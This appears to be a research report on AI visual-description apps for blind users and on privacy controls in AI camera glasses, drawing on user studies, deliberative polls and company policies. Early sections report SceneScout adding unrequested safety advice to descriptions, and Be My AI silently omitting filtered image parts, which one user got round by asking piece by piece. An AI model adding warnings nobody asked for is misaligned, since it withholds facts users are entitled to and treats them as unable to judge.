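Suppose that *p* is 80 per cent and *d* is 95 per cent. If the picture covers the whole table, one "no" reduces the chance to about 17 per cent, and it makes sense to look elsewhere. If the picture covers only half the table, the chance is still 68 per cent. Five "no" answers without moving the camera only reduce it to 67 per cent, even if the model examines the picture afresh each time, but they sound like strong evidence to the person asking.

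A better model would raise *d*, but the main problem was that the participant didn't know *c*. Gao and colleagues conclude that assistants should help users check whether the camera has captured the relevant area, and people in *Say It My Way* wanted the same help. One woman looking for her television remote wanted the app to simply say that it didn't see one, so that she could take the next picture faster. Others asked Be My AI how to take a better photograph and got general advice about good lighting and a steady hand, but the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or cut off. The woman who photographed her hand on the bottle had found her own solution, using her hand to tell where the picture was.

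Descriptions can also leave out things that are in the picture. A participant who photographed a large restaurant menu found that the app kept skipping sections. She suggested that it first list the sections, such as appetisers and desserts, and then ask which she wanted to hear. An outline like that adds only a few words and lets a listener notice a gap without seeing the page. Another participant learned that the app had left out parts of a picture because its filter flagged them as inappropriate. Knowing about the filter let him work around it by asking about pictures piece by piece from then on.

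Steering can also make an app leave out information the user needs. The researchers' example of chain-of-thought prompting tells the app to mention only the soup box. In the laboratory, one participant used the same technique to ask whether any cups of liquid stood near the soup, because she didn't want to knock one over. If she had used the example prompt instead, an app that followed it correctly would not have mentioned a cup.

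### What a model assumes about its user

A model that chooses details for a blind person must rely on assumptions about what blind people need, and participants in *SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) often disliked the assumptions behind its descriptions. SceneScout is an AI agent that describes street-level photographs from Apple Maps so that people can preview a route or explore a neighbourhood before going there. Ten people with visual impairments, nine of them totally blind, tried it for both purposes.

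One description mentioned wide sidewalks but advised caution because of parked vehicles. A participant objected: "Don't tell me what I should do. Tell me the information." Another said that the system couldn't know how someone would cross a street, since they might use a different app or call a friend. Participants also didn't want it to explain that tactile paving is for blind people.

These complaints are about content as well as manners, because a model that treats its user as easily endangered will give warnings in place of other information. When the model described an area as quiet and residential, one participant asked how it knew. He wanted the facts so that he could draw the conclusion himself. The word "quiet" leaves out the evidence behind it, which makes the description almost impossible for the user to check.

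*Sighted by Default* (2025) examines the opposite mistake, describing a scene as if the user can see it. Be My AI did this whenever it placed an object at the "top left of the image". When a participant in *Say It My Way* told the app that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, it described more of the nearby objects and how they related to the one she wanted. Telling an assistant about a disability can therefore improve its selection, but it can also prompt the unwanted advice. Participants wanted the assistant to use information about them to choose better facts, without adding advice.

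Participants could not easily check the facts either. Jain and colleagues found that 72 per cent of SceneScout's descriptions were accurate. Many of the errors were plausible additions, misread text or mixed-up positions, which someone who can't see the picture may never catch. Participants did catch a few in places they knew, including a street name that didn't belong there. They would have had less chance of catching errors in an unfamiliar city, where they most wanted a preview.

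People in *Say It My Way* devised their own ways to check the AI's answers. They touched the object, compared two apps or asked a sighted person, especially for medicines. One woman asked about a colour several times and trusted the answer if it stayed the same. This catches random errors, but not consistent ones, such as a model always mistaking navy for black. A man who knows what his own street looks like can check descriptions of that street better than any of these methods would allow.

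### Phones, collars and videos

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people wearing AI glasses. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied a phone app, Cheema and colleagues used videos on a computer, and SceneScout's users sat at a screen. Participants tested LifeInsight mainly with the camera on a collar or in the hand. Two recent studies also used phones. In *InSight* (2026), 21 people followed spoken directions from a phone strapped to the chest, and in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), two researchers accompanied eight people as they used one.

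Moving from phones to glasses would affect some findings more than others. A person with a phone controls the sensing stage because she decides when to take each picture and where to point the camera, even if the picture turns out badly. Glasses would leave both hands free for a cane or a guide dog's harness, and she could aim them by turning her head. But if the glasses took pictures automatically, she would lose the choice of when to take them, which every participant in *Say It My Way* had. The problems with long replies and forgotten preferences should be almost the same on glasses, because they arise after the picture reaches the model.

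The samples are also small. Six of the 11 participants in *Say It My Way* objected to the missing first question. Even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with anything from about 23 to 83 per cent of blind users objecting. The researchers recruited through their own mailing list, a national organisation of blind people and word of mouth, so the sample wasn't random. SceneScout's participants all worked for a large technology company. Some of the praise may also have been politeness. In the laboratory, one woman told Be My AI that its answer was helpful, although she hadn't managed to find the door from its answers alone.

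A second diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), makes the general pattern more credible. It reports 553 entries by 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built by the researchers for two weeks. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a man who photographed his clay sculptures, listened to the description and then, without being taught to, asked about the parts one by one.

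### The case for describing without being asked

All the controls described so far depend on the user making a request, and there is a serious argument against this approach. Sighted people learn most of what they know about a street without asking. If a blind person has to request each fact, she will learn only about things she already suspects are there. A participant in *SceneScout* praised it for details that "a blind person might not know how to ask" about. Another was pleased to hear about the skywalks that connect buildings in Minneapolis, because he had needed other people to tell him about them when he first moved there.

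*Say It My Way* also supports this argument, even though its participants complained about long descriptions. A tenth of the diary conversations ended with the first description, and in nearly all of those the user had what she needed. One woman photographed the view from her plane seat and learned that another plane was parked alongside, which she was unlikely to have thought to ask about. On VizWiz, an earlier service where people answered blind users' questions about their photographs, 44 per cent of sampled questions asked what something was. In the Be My AI diaries the share was about 9 per cent, probably because the automatic description had already named the object.

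Some systems go further and describe things as the user moves about. The University of Michigan's *Real-time descriptions of surroundings for people who are blind* (2024) presents live narration from a tool called WorldScribe as a way to free people to concentrate on other tasks or enjoy their surroundings. StateScribe, by Chang, Jiang and Natalie (2026), announces what has changed since the user's last visit to a place. Nine blind and low-vision people who used it at three real locations became more aware of changes there. Relying on users to ask about changes works poorly, since someone who doesn't know that a bench has moved has no reason to ask about it. Surveys have also found public support for this kind of help for disabled people.

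The man in Minneapolis is more independent of other people, since he no longer has to ask a neighbour about the skywalks, but he now depends on a model to mention them. Whether he has more say over what he learns depends on how the model chooses what to mention and whether he can change that. Unrequested speech can also distract someone who finds her way partly by ear. One participant in *Say It My Way* wouldn't use the app in the street because it would make her less aware of her surroundings.

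SceneScout's exploration mode comes closest to combining the two. The user states a purpose, such as looking for a quiet place to live, and adds keywords, and the agent then describes each block without waiting for questions. One woman wanted to hear about buses, because she disliked the subway, and about parking, because her partner drove. Participants rated these descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.9 for the route previews, which took no keywords. The keywords alone don't explain that gap, since route directions also have to be more exact to be useful. Participants liked choosing keywords, and they also wanted to be able to change or delete the ones on SceneScout's starting list.

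## Surveys of what people want to control

SceneScout's users could say which keywords they wanted because they had tried the system. Most people have never worn AI glasses, so researchers have to describe the glasses and ask what the wider public would accept. They have mostly asked when glasses may watch and record, and rarely how glasses should choose what to say.

### Three proposals for a camera

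In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI glasses with 319 people, a sample meant to represent the US population. They used deliberative polling, in which organisers survey people before and after a period of learning and discussion. Between the surveys, participants received arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups over video and put questions to experts. The results came out in June 2026.

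Participants rated three proposals separately, so they could support more than one. The table gives percentages before and after the discussions and leaves out people who placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to capture | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
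| The glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3 → 46.0 | 29.4 → 32.9 | 14.9 → 4.4 |
| The wearer controls when the AI processes, and it captures only at her direction | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 3.4 | 10.0 → 1.9 |

Glasses that decide on their own were unpopular before discussion and more so after it, with their average rating falling from 3.1 to 2.4, apparently out of 10. The share of the same people who thought AI had a good effect on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent, so general hostility to AI doesn't explain the fall.

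Some of the other changes come from people who had no opinion at first. Among respondents who gave an opinion, support for glasses that ask first was 48.5 per cent before the forum and 48.1 per cent after it, and the average rating barely changed (5.57 to 5.61). Support for direction by the wearer still rises when calculated this way, but from 80.6 to 87.2 per cent, about half the increase in the table.

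The organisers also asked participants to imagine a world ten years from now in which many people wear AI glasses. The answers were much the same. After discussion, 16.2 per cent supported glasses that decide alone, 40.5 per cent supported glasses that ask first and 82.6 per cent supported glasses that the wearer directs. Many participants expected the technology to handle more by itself by then, often provided people could adjust it in the settings. Others feared that wearers would lose independence and the habit of thinking critically.

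Participants disliked autonomous glasses except in emergencies, when the glasses might switch themselves on and record, and for disabled people, who could use constant processing to interpret their surroundings without granting permission each time. The exception for disabled people fits what blind users said about learning things they would not have known to ask about. The emergency exception is harder to combine with the proposal that most participants supported, because a camera can't detect an emergency unless it is already processing the scene. A motion sensor could detect a fall with the camera off, but not a robbery.

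### Who should decide, and where

The forum also covered who should decide how people may use AI glasses in public, at work or school, and in private. A parallel forum in India had 261 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported their answers separately. These are the percentages in support after discussion.

| Who should decide | Public, US | Public, India | Work or school, US | Work or school, India | Private, US | Private, India |
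|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 67.9 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| The workplace or school | – | – | 80.4 | 79.6 | – | – |
| Governments | 38.9 | 74.1 | 36.0 | 70.5 | 15.2 | 47.3 |
| Companies | 23.9 | 53.3 | 34.1 | 55.5 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| The AI assistant | 19.6 | 50.0 | 18.7 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| Nobody (no rules) | 24.3 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 36.8 | 45.4 | 47.1 |

Americans wanted wearers to decide in public and at home, but preferred to let the institution decide at work and school, where they worried about cheating and data security. Support for letting the institution decide rose by nearly 18 points during the forum. Even at home, many thought a wearer should get other people's consent before recording in a shared space.

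Indian participants were more willing to let governments decide, and half would let the assistant decide in public. After discussion, support for glasses that capture on their own fell from 52.5 to 39.4 per cent, while 76.1 per cent supported glasses that ask first and 81.2 per cent supported direction by the wearer. At least a fifth must therefore have supported both glasses that decide alone and glasses that capture only when told to. Some may have been happy with either, and others may have tended to agree with whatever the organisers proposed. The three proposals ranked in the same order as in the United States, but the levels of support are hard to compare. The sample was also unusually educated and urban for India, with 45 per cent graduates and 63 per cent living in cities.

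### Reading the 85 per cent

Meta had an obvious interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he wants the assistant on its glasses to become a personal agent that is "with you all day long", according to UploadVR. A planned feature called "super sensing" might remind a wearer to pick up her keys. The participants' answers were inconvenient for these plans, which makes it less likely that Meta steered the participants. Still, a fifth of the American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group.

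Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) reports that participants most supported "having controls available" for processing and capture. That wording is milder than the results, because a menu that lets people turn off constant capture would fit it, while participants had endorsed capture only at the wearer's direction. Meta's product teams receive briefings on the forum, but the company doesn't commit to following the results.

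The proposals also combined processing with capture. None described glasses that watch all day and save nothing, though someone could want these, for example to remind her about her keys. The 72.7 per cent who opposed the first proposal may have objected to the constant watching, the saving or both. Many of their stated worries, such as leaks and people who don't want to be recorded, are mainly about saving. Glasses that ask before they capture would also have to process the scene continually to know when to ask. Participants who supported them may not have realised this, since at least 31 per cent of Americans supported both these glasses and wearer control over when processing happens.

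A control group answered both surveys without attending. The lab's report on the American forum compares the two groups only at the start, when they held similar views on all but two proposals. Without the control group's later answers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the discussions rather than from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

Participants learned some definitions but little about how AI works. After the forum, 13.4 per cent correctly identified the kind of data that large language models use, compared with 12.0 per cent before, and 47.2 per cent knew how AI models learn. Four in ten still didn't choose the accurate description of AI wearables, even after discussing them at the forum. People can sensibly object to constant recording without knowing any of this. Their lack of knowledge matters more if their answers are meant to show what they think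 about a learned importance criterion, which is hard to picture even with some technical knowledge.

No question at the forum covered who should set the criterion for a summary. The closest was whether the assistant should decide how people may *use* the glasses, which concerns permitted behaviour. A woman at the market who directs every capture has full control over sensing and storing, but she still hears "a cheese stall with several customers", with no mention of the allergy card, because someone else decided what the description would include. The 85.5 per cent therefore supported a strong override at two selection points, sensing and storing, and there is no figure from the forum for the others.

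In *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection*, Gallardo, Choy and colleagues interviewed 21 people who already used augmented reality about 15 types of data that future glasses might collect and five ways of using it. Participants wanted notice, consent, control over collection and use, and a limit to what was necessary. These preferences concern data about the wearer, which is a separate matter from what information the glasses should give the wearer.

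### What wearers would offer and bystanders expect

People who want to control their own glasses might feel differently about glasses worn by others. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 wearers and 293 bystanders in China about the same six situations: a street with travelling companions, a shopping centre, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Wearers said how reasonable it would be to record, what they would tell people and which protections they would provide. Bystanders said what they would expect. Both groups answered on seven-point scales.

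Wearers found recording fairly reasonable everywhere, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 among strangers in the gym. Bystanders were more concerned about privacy overall (5.07 against 4.59 for wearers). They also expected significantly more than wearers would provide on control over sharing and on consent before recording. These gaps were widest in the gym, at 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for prior consent.

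Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to "structural incompatibilities" rather than a lack of goodwill, which seems too strong. The overall difference in privacy concern is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Of the ten kinds of information and protection in the survey, only those two showed a significant difference between the groups across all situations. When the researchers averaged each person's answers about information and about protection, neither average differed significantly between wearers and bystanders. The groups do disagree, but mainly about the two things that would give a bystander the most power over a recording.

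The groups differed in more than their role. The team recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups and brand communities. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses; the rest were potential users. Wearers who knew the technology better were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders were concerned however much they knew. Experience may reassure wearers, or people who worry less may be more likely to take up the glasses.

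Only 41.3 per cent of bystanders and 35.3 per cent of wearers considered the small recording light sufficient. Most bystanders preferred a sound, and most wearers were willing to tell people themselves. But one experienced user asked, "I know, but can I stop it?", pointing out that no signal by itself lets people stop the recording.

### Recording, recognising and guessing

Bystanders' preferences depend on what the glasses do with an image as well as on whether they save it. In *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022) asked 102 people about eleven activities, including using the camera, identifying someone from a face and estimating someone's emotions or pulse. Participants said whether the wearer could do each one by default or needed the bystander's agreement first. They answered separately for close friends, friends, familiar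 strangers, strangers and strangers with accessibility needs.

When the wearer was a stranger, more than 80 per cent of respondents wanted three activities off by default: inferring a person's internal state, sensing their physiological state and capturing them in three dimensions. About three quarters were at least somewhat concerned about strangers identifying them or inferring characteristics such as their age or sexuality. Respondents were more permissive towards friends and towards strangers with accessibility needs. One woman was happy to share data about her movements with someone with a visual disability.

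Being filtered out bothered them much less. More than half would let any wearer, even a stranger, remove or block parts of reality by default, including ignoring a person. This bears on which importance criteria bystanders would accept. If the woman at the market tells her glasses to skip the other customers and mention only prices, those customers would probably not mind. If she tells them to report who looks annoyed with her, most would want the glasses to get their agreement first. A rule about capture would treat both settings alike, because neither has to save a picture.

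More than half of the participants hadn't known that such devices might detect emotions or physiological signs, even though O'Hagan and colleagues had recruited mainly through groups interested in virtual and augmented reality. About 55 per cent said the survey had made them less comfortable with everyday headsets. They had just seen invasive possibilities, some far from anything on sale, so their answers may overstate how uncomfortable people would be with a tourist translating a menu. But people can't object to an inference they don't know about, so their silence in public shouldn't count as acceptance.

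### When one person's control costs another's

Giving the wearer more control can also benefit bystanders. If the woman at the market can set her glasses to capture only when she asks, the stallholder ends up in fewer recordings. Their interests conflict when she uses her control to get more information about other people, or to keep it for longer.

Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues staged this conflict in *Don't look at me like that*. Fifty people, nearly all students, wore augmented reality glasses and talked to three partners in turn, for three or four minutes each, to choose one to go to a pub quiz with. The glasses seemed to recognise each partner's face and displayed facts about them, but the researchers had entered the facts beforehand. Each participant had stated how much they wanted to see about others and how much they would share about themselves: only a name, a name and occupation,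 or both plus hobbies and home town.

In one round, both partners saw only as much as the more private of the two was willing to share. In the other two, each saw as much as they had asked to see, which gave wearers complete control over the level of detail and left their partners with no control over what to reveal. In one of these two rounds, the glasses also told people which facts about them their partner could see. Participants found that helpful, but most said it wasn't enough. One wanted the information about him to be "decided by me, not by the person who is looking at me".

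Many participants preferred that both partners see the same amount, but others thought people naturally differ in curiosity. The questionnaires showed no significant differences between the rounds, even in how much control participants felt they had. Two of the three questionnaires were not very reliable, and the conversations were short, so the interviews are the better evidence. They show why equal information isn't equal control, since two wearers could both see everything about each other without either having agreed to it.

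A wearer's choice of which things her glasses mention can't always be separated from other people's say in what the glasses mention about them, because things can reveal a great deal about people. She could decide alone whether to hear cheese prices, but the label on a stranger's medicine also reveals something about the stranger. Gao and colleagues note in their review that inferring what is relevant to a wearer doesn't give permission to disclose it. Even if the wearer alone chooses what her glasses select, someone else may therefore need to limit what they disclose.

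Wang and colleagues looked for such limits in a second study. Ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an owner of camera glasses, rated twelve ways to protect bystanders. Both groups rated geofencing, which turns recording off automatically in certain places, highest for privacy (6.8 out of 7 from researchers and 6.0 from owners). An app that asks each bystander for permission also scored well for privacy, but owners gave it only 2.6 for ease of use. For places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60 to 70 per cent chose geofencing, though some participants thought mandatory restrictions made for "deliberately crippled products".

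Geofencing protects people in a changing room by removing the wearer's override. That is harder to defend in a hospital, where a blind patient might need her glasses to find the right door. A rule that separated processing from capture could stop the glasses from saving pictures but still let them describe the corridor. The glasses could also still describe other patients, and O'Hagan and colleagues' participants would want a say in that.

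Some institutions already limit AI glasses, much as the American forum participants wanted workplaces and schools to do. Schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban them, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned smart glasses in 2026, even for people who need the lenses to see. Bystanders may also have legal rights regardless of a venue's rules.

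### Saying and doing

All of these surveys record what people say they want. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 65 to 90 per cent of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about a wearer who was recording. The most common choice was to avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 per cent said they would ask the wearer to stop. But they would first have to notice the glasses, and asking a stranger to stop is much harder than saying in a survey that you would.

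There is a little evidence about what people have already done, though it consists of anecdotes and self-reports. Fortune (2026) reported that people who want to avoid being filmed joke about singing Disney songs, and that others use software or physical tricks. In the survey behind *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), Americans under 30 were twice as likely as adults in general to say that camera glasses had changed how they act in public.

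The same survey included 103 owners of smart glasses. Of these, 19 per cent said always-on video or AI memory had been important when they decided to buy, and more than half named hands-free video. So most owners weren't looking for a device that remembers everything, which roughly fits the forum, but a sizeable minority were. Buyers couldn't choose between glasses that let them set what counts as important and glasses that didn't, so sales can't show whether people would pay for that control.

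Wearers who say they want control may not use it. Many people searching for virtual gems left a distracting navigation aid on, and blind users mostly asked plain questions instead of using the steering techniques they had learned. The preference may still be sincere, because people can want an off switch they hardly ever use, just as train passengers want an emergency brake.

The default setting matters. Suppose a manufacturer randomly gave half its new customers glasses that capture only on request and the other half glasses that also capture on their own, with an equally simple switch between the two. If nearly everyone kept their original setting, the forum's 85.5 per cent would be a poor forecast of how people use their glasses, and whoever chose the default would largely determine when the glasses capture.

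## What glasses on sale let wearers see and change

A company can also change a default after people have bought the glasses. In April 2025, Meta emailed owners of its Ray-Ban glasses about two such changes, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). The assistant's camera features would stay on unless the owner turned off "Hey Meta", the phrase that wakes it. Meta would also store voice recordings by default. It removed the setting that had let owners refuse, so they could only delete recordings after Meta had stored them.

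### Meta's voice recordings

The notice that took effect on 29 April 2025 allowed Meta to keep transcripts and recordings for up to a year. It made an exception for "false wakes", when the glasses start listening by mistake. Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* quotes Meta's promise to delete these within 90 days of detection. If Meta's systems never detect the mistake, the one-year limit presumably applies, even though neither the wearer nor the person next to her knew the glasses were listening.

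Deleting recordings gives wearers less control than refusing to have them stored. A wearer who makes 20 requests a day and deletes her recordings every Sunday will have about 140 on Meta's servers just before each deletion. Meta promises only to stop using recordings for product development once they are deleted, according to The Decoder, so it may already have used some of them.

Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* explains how to open the voice activity log in the phone app and download stored transcripts and audio. Meta also tells owners there that trained reviewers check, for example, whether the glasses took a photo when asked. A wearer can learn from the log that the glasses misheard "cheese" as "keys", but not why the assistant mentioned the coffee stall.

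Owners in some countries seem to have more choice. Under Meta's notice for Canada, owners can turn storage off, and Meta promises to delete each recording immediately after processing it. Under its notice for India, Meta stores transcripts by default, but owners can change that, and it stores audio only if they opt in. Neither notice is dated, so the differences may reflect when Meta wrote them as well as where they apply. Voice controls work with storage off in both countries, so Meta had no technical need to remove the setting elsewhere.

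Meta warns Canadians that if they turn storage off, they won't be able to hear, view or delete recordings, because none will exist. Most people are better off with the added privacy, but they lose the ability to check what their glasses captured.

### Two kinds of picture

What happens to a picture after it is taken also depends on whether the wearer saved it or the glasses took it for an AI feature. Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses* describes how saved photos move from the glasses to the phone's photo app. A Meta privacy FAQ on the website of the retailer Sunglass Hut says that Meta doesn't use photos in the phone's gallery to train AI models.

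The second kind of picture never reaches the camera roll. If the woman at the market asks what a sign means, the glasses take a picture, and Meta stores it. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reported in August 2026 that contractors review and label such pictures to train Meta's AI. In 2025, The Decoder had reported, citing a Meta spokesman, that camera recordings would not be used to train AI for now. Meta may have meant only the first kind of picture, but an owner who read that report had little reason to expect contractors to look at the second.

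In September 2026, Meta let owners of its glasses refuse to contribute pictures for AI training. Bell (2026), in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, described the choice as an opt-out, so owners who do nothing continue to contribute. The setting is called "Store visual data from AI experiences". According to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), which summarises Meta's help page, turning it off means Meta doesn't store the pictures used to answer the wearer's questions, show them to reviewers or train on them. Wearers can change the setting at any time, but the change affects only future pictures.

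This is a real gain in control, but it has two weaknesses. First, one switch covers storage, human review and training, although consent should be specific to each kind of processing. A wearer who wants help finding her umbrella can't let Meta store the picture of the bench for that purpose while refusing to let contractors see it. Meta warns that visual reminders may work less well with the switch off.

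Second, the setting doesn't cover the AI's text descriptions of the pictures. Meta could delete the picture of the market and still keep the description "a cheese stall with several customers". This exception may soon matter more. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times described a prototype of Meta's "super sensing" glasses that would store only metadata from images and sound, which AI models could then search. People inside Meta reportedly disagree about whether to train AI on that data. If Meta kept the present setting for such glasses, and "metadata" included descriptions, turning the setting off would leave most of the record in place.

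Meta also asks owners whether to share "Additional Data" about how they use the device. This data excludes their photos and videos. Parvez (2026), in *4 Ray-Ban Meta privacy settings you should change before wearing them*, recommends turning off cloud storage as well as the AI-training features.

### The people who looked

The choice over human review arrived six months after two Swedish news outlets reported, in March 2026, that data labellers in Kenya were viewing and annotating uncensored footage from Meta's glasses, some of it sexual or violent. Meta ended its contract with those workers less than two months after the reports, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026). More than 70 people have since sued the company, claiming that it exposed their intimate images to such workers. Some say they hadn't known their glasses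 had captured those moments.

There is strong evidence that people review wearers' pictures, because Meta acknowledges it. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company, like many others, sometimes uses contractors "when people share content with Meta AI", and that it filters the data to protect privacy. The evidence for what the Kenyan workers saw comes from the Swedish reporting, and no court has yet tested the plaintiffs' claims. Meta's account and the workers' could both be true, since a filter can remove most identifying material and still miss some.

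Meta's word "share" makes the practice sound more deliberate than it is. A person who shares a photo usually chooses the photo and who will see it. A wearer who asks her glasses what is in her soup chooses neither, and the picture may also show her husband or her medicine. She has agreed to get an answer, but it's doubtful that she has also agreed to show her kitchen to a contractor unless somebody told her about the contractor first.

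Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, drew the same distinction in a letter to Meta in late October 2026. They contrasted human review for a service that the person in the picture knowingly requested with human review of unsuspecting people's intimate moments to train AI. They accused Meta of exploiting sensitive information for commercial benefit, and of releasing its first glasses in 2021 after identifying risks to bystanders and vulnerable people. They described the product as "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*).

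The senators also cited an investigation by 404 Media into men who used the glasses to film themselves soliciting massage workers. They asked whether Meta had evaluated the glasses' potential for voyeurism, what images it trains on, and whether people can have data about themselves deleted. On this last point, the September setting is limited because only the wearer can turn it off, not the people in her pictures, such as the stallholder.

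Meta had until 25 November to answer the senators' letter, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta replied, and two senators acting on their own can't compel it to. Before the letter, in July, Instagram's chief had announced a ban on users who post videos of themselves harassing people with the glasses. Meta had also updated the glasses that summer so that they don't record when someone covers the light. These measures address the complaint about harassment better than the complaint about training.

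### Whom Google's features protect

Google announced its glasses' privacy features on 12 November 2026 in Izadi (2026), *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. The glasses aren't on sale yet, so nobody has tested them in ordinary use. Pogorelec describes the features most fully, and KSL also reports the rule about apps.

| Feature | Whom it mainly protects | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| A recording light, and sensors that block photos and video if someone covers or tampers with it | Bystanders who can see the light and know what it means | Google describes it for pictures saved to the gallery |
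| Face redaction before Gemini processes a picture | Bystanders | Doesn't apply to saved photos and videos, and the wearer can't ask who somebody is |
| No use of Gemini's camera pictures for training or advertising | Wearers and bystanders | The wearer has to rely on Google's promise |
| Encryption on the glasses and on the way to the phone or cloud | Wearers and bystanders, against outsiders | Gemini still has to read the picture when it arrives |
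| Microphones that focus on the wearer's voice by default | Bystanders | Gemini may miss something the wearer wanted it to hear |
| Permission before an app can use the camera | Wearers | Doesn't settle what the app does afterwards |
| A ban on apps that identify faces in real time or stream live to social media | Bystanders | Removes uses that some wearers might want |

Most of these features protect bystanders, who told Google in its research that they worried about being filmed without their knowledge. In July, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* asked whether the light would come on when Gemini analyses a live view without saving a photo. Google's later description of the light mentions only photos and videos for the gallery, so a bystander who sees no light can't be sure the camera is off.

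Juston Payne, who manages the product at Google, told CNN that alerting bystanders to nearby glasses can be "weirdly disempowering", because they don't know what to do next. Google is also studying limits on the camera in certain places. In Wang and colleagues' study, both researchers and owners of camera glasses rated this option highest for privacy. Payne said that a wearer might get round such limits by putting her phone in airplane mode, and that the limits would require location data, which raises another privacy problem.

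The promise about AI training is probably the most valuable one for wearers. Meta trains on the pictures used to answer questions unless the owner opts out, whereas Google promises not to. Since people often keep the default setting, Google's rule should protect far more of them. But it gives the wearer no control. She can't, for instance, choose to keep the pictures in her history, even if she took them alone in her own kitchen.

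Google may also disable the glasses if the wearer breaks its terms. She has to promise to ask people before recording them, not to film in sensitive places and to leave the light uncovered. Pogorelec's account doesn't explain how Google would detect a breach or how an owner could appeal. A blind owner would lose much more than a tourist if Google disabled her glasses by mistake.

Samsung also presents privacy as its own concern. Farooqui (2026), in *This is how Samsung calms privacy concerns with its Intelligent Eyewear glasses*, credits Samsung with "robust privacy functionality". BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that Jay Kim, a Samsung executive, told Reuters that the devices that win would be those that are more natural, useful and trusted. The specific commitments about pictures and training come from Google.

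### The husband who stopped listening

Even Realities, a smaller company, sells glasses that avoid most of these problems because they can't take pictures. Its Even G2 has a display but no camera or speakers, Gizmodo reported. The glasses do pick up sound, though, and a feature called Conversate transcribes speech and shows the wearer a summary of the key points.

An editor at Tom's Guide was using Even Realities' glasses during a call with his wife at one in the morning when his attention slipped, and she asked what she had just said. He could answer because the glasses had been summarising the call. The headline of Tom's Guide's *I grilled Even Realities' CEO* says the glasses "covertly saved" the chat, meaning that they rescued it, though the phrase sounds like a secret recording. The editor describes live transcription and doesn't report finding a stored recording.

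The case is still a good example of selection. For those few seconds, the editor had no source of information except the summary, much like a blind person who asks an app about a photograph. If the summary had kept his wife's remark about the weekend but dropped the one about her mother, he would have confidently repeated the first, and she would probably have noticed the omission before he did. She was also the bystander, and because they were on the phone, she couldn't see a recording light.

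The editor asked Will Wang, the company's founder and chief executive, whether such glasses damage people's attention to one another. Wang replied that people had the same worry about smartphones, and that a well-designed display keeps wearers looking at the physical world instead of down at a phone. He called the aim "undisturbed connection" and said the company's design choices "always put the user in the driver's seat", for example by letting people choose when they want AI cues.

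Choosing when the cues appear is a useful override, but it doesn't let the wearer decide what counts as a key point. Wang's answer is more about distraction than about selection or storage. The editor admits that the display also made it easier not to listen.

### Seven questions for three products

The table compares what the company statements and press reports above establish. "Unclear" means these sources don't show whether the control exists.

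| Can the wearer ... | Meta's camera glasses | Google and Samsung | Even G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| see what the glasses sent to the model? | Voice: yes, in a log. Pictures behind questions: not in the camera roll | Pictures: not in the Gemini history. Voice: unclear | No pictures to send. Speech: unclear |
| see what the company stored or inferred? | Stored voice: yes. AI-written descriptions: unclear | Unclear | Sees summaries during a conversation; stored data unclear |
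| delete it? | Voice: yes. Earlier pictures: unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| correct it? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| set what the assistant should mention or ignore? | By asking, one answer or conversation at a time | By asking; lasting preferences unclear | Unclear |
| turn off unrequested help? | Can turn off "Hey Meta", which also stops camera AI | Starts questions herself; switches for suggestions unclear | Can choose when to get AI cues, according to Wang |
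| refuse use for training? | Pictures behind questions: yes, by opting out. Voice: by deleting it, or by a setting in some countries | Google doesn't train on Gemini's pictures. Voice: unclear | Unclear |
| *Default and date* | Voice storage and camera AI on since April 2025; opt-out for pictures since September 2026 | Privacy features announced on 12 November 2026, before sales begin | Unclear |

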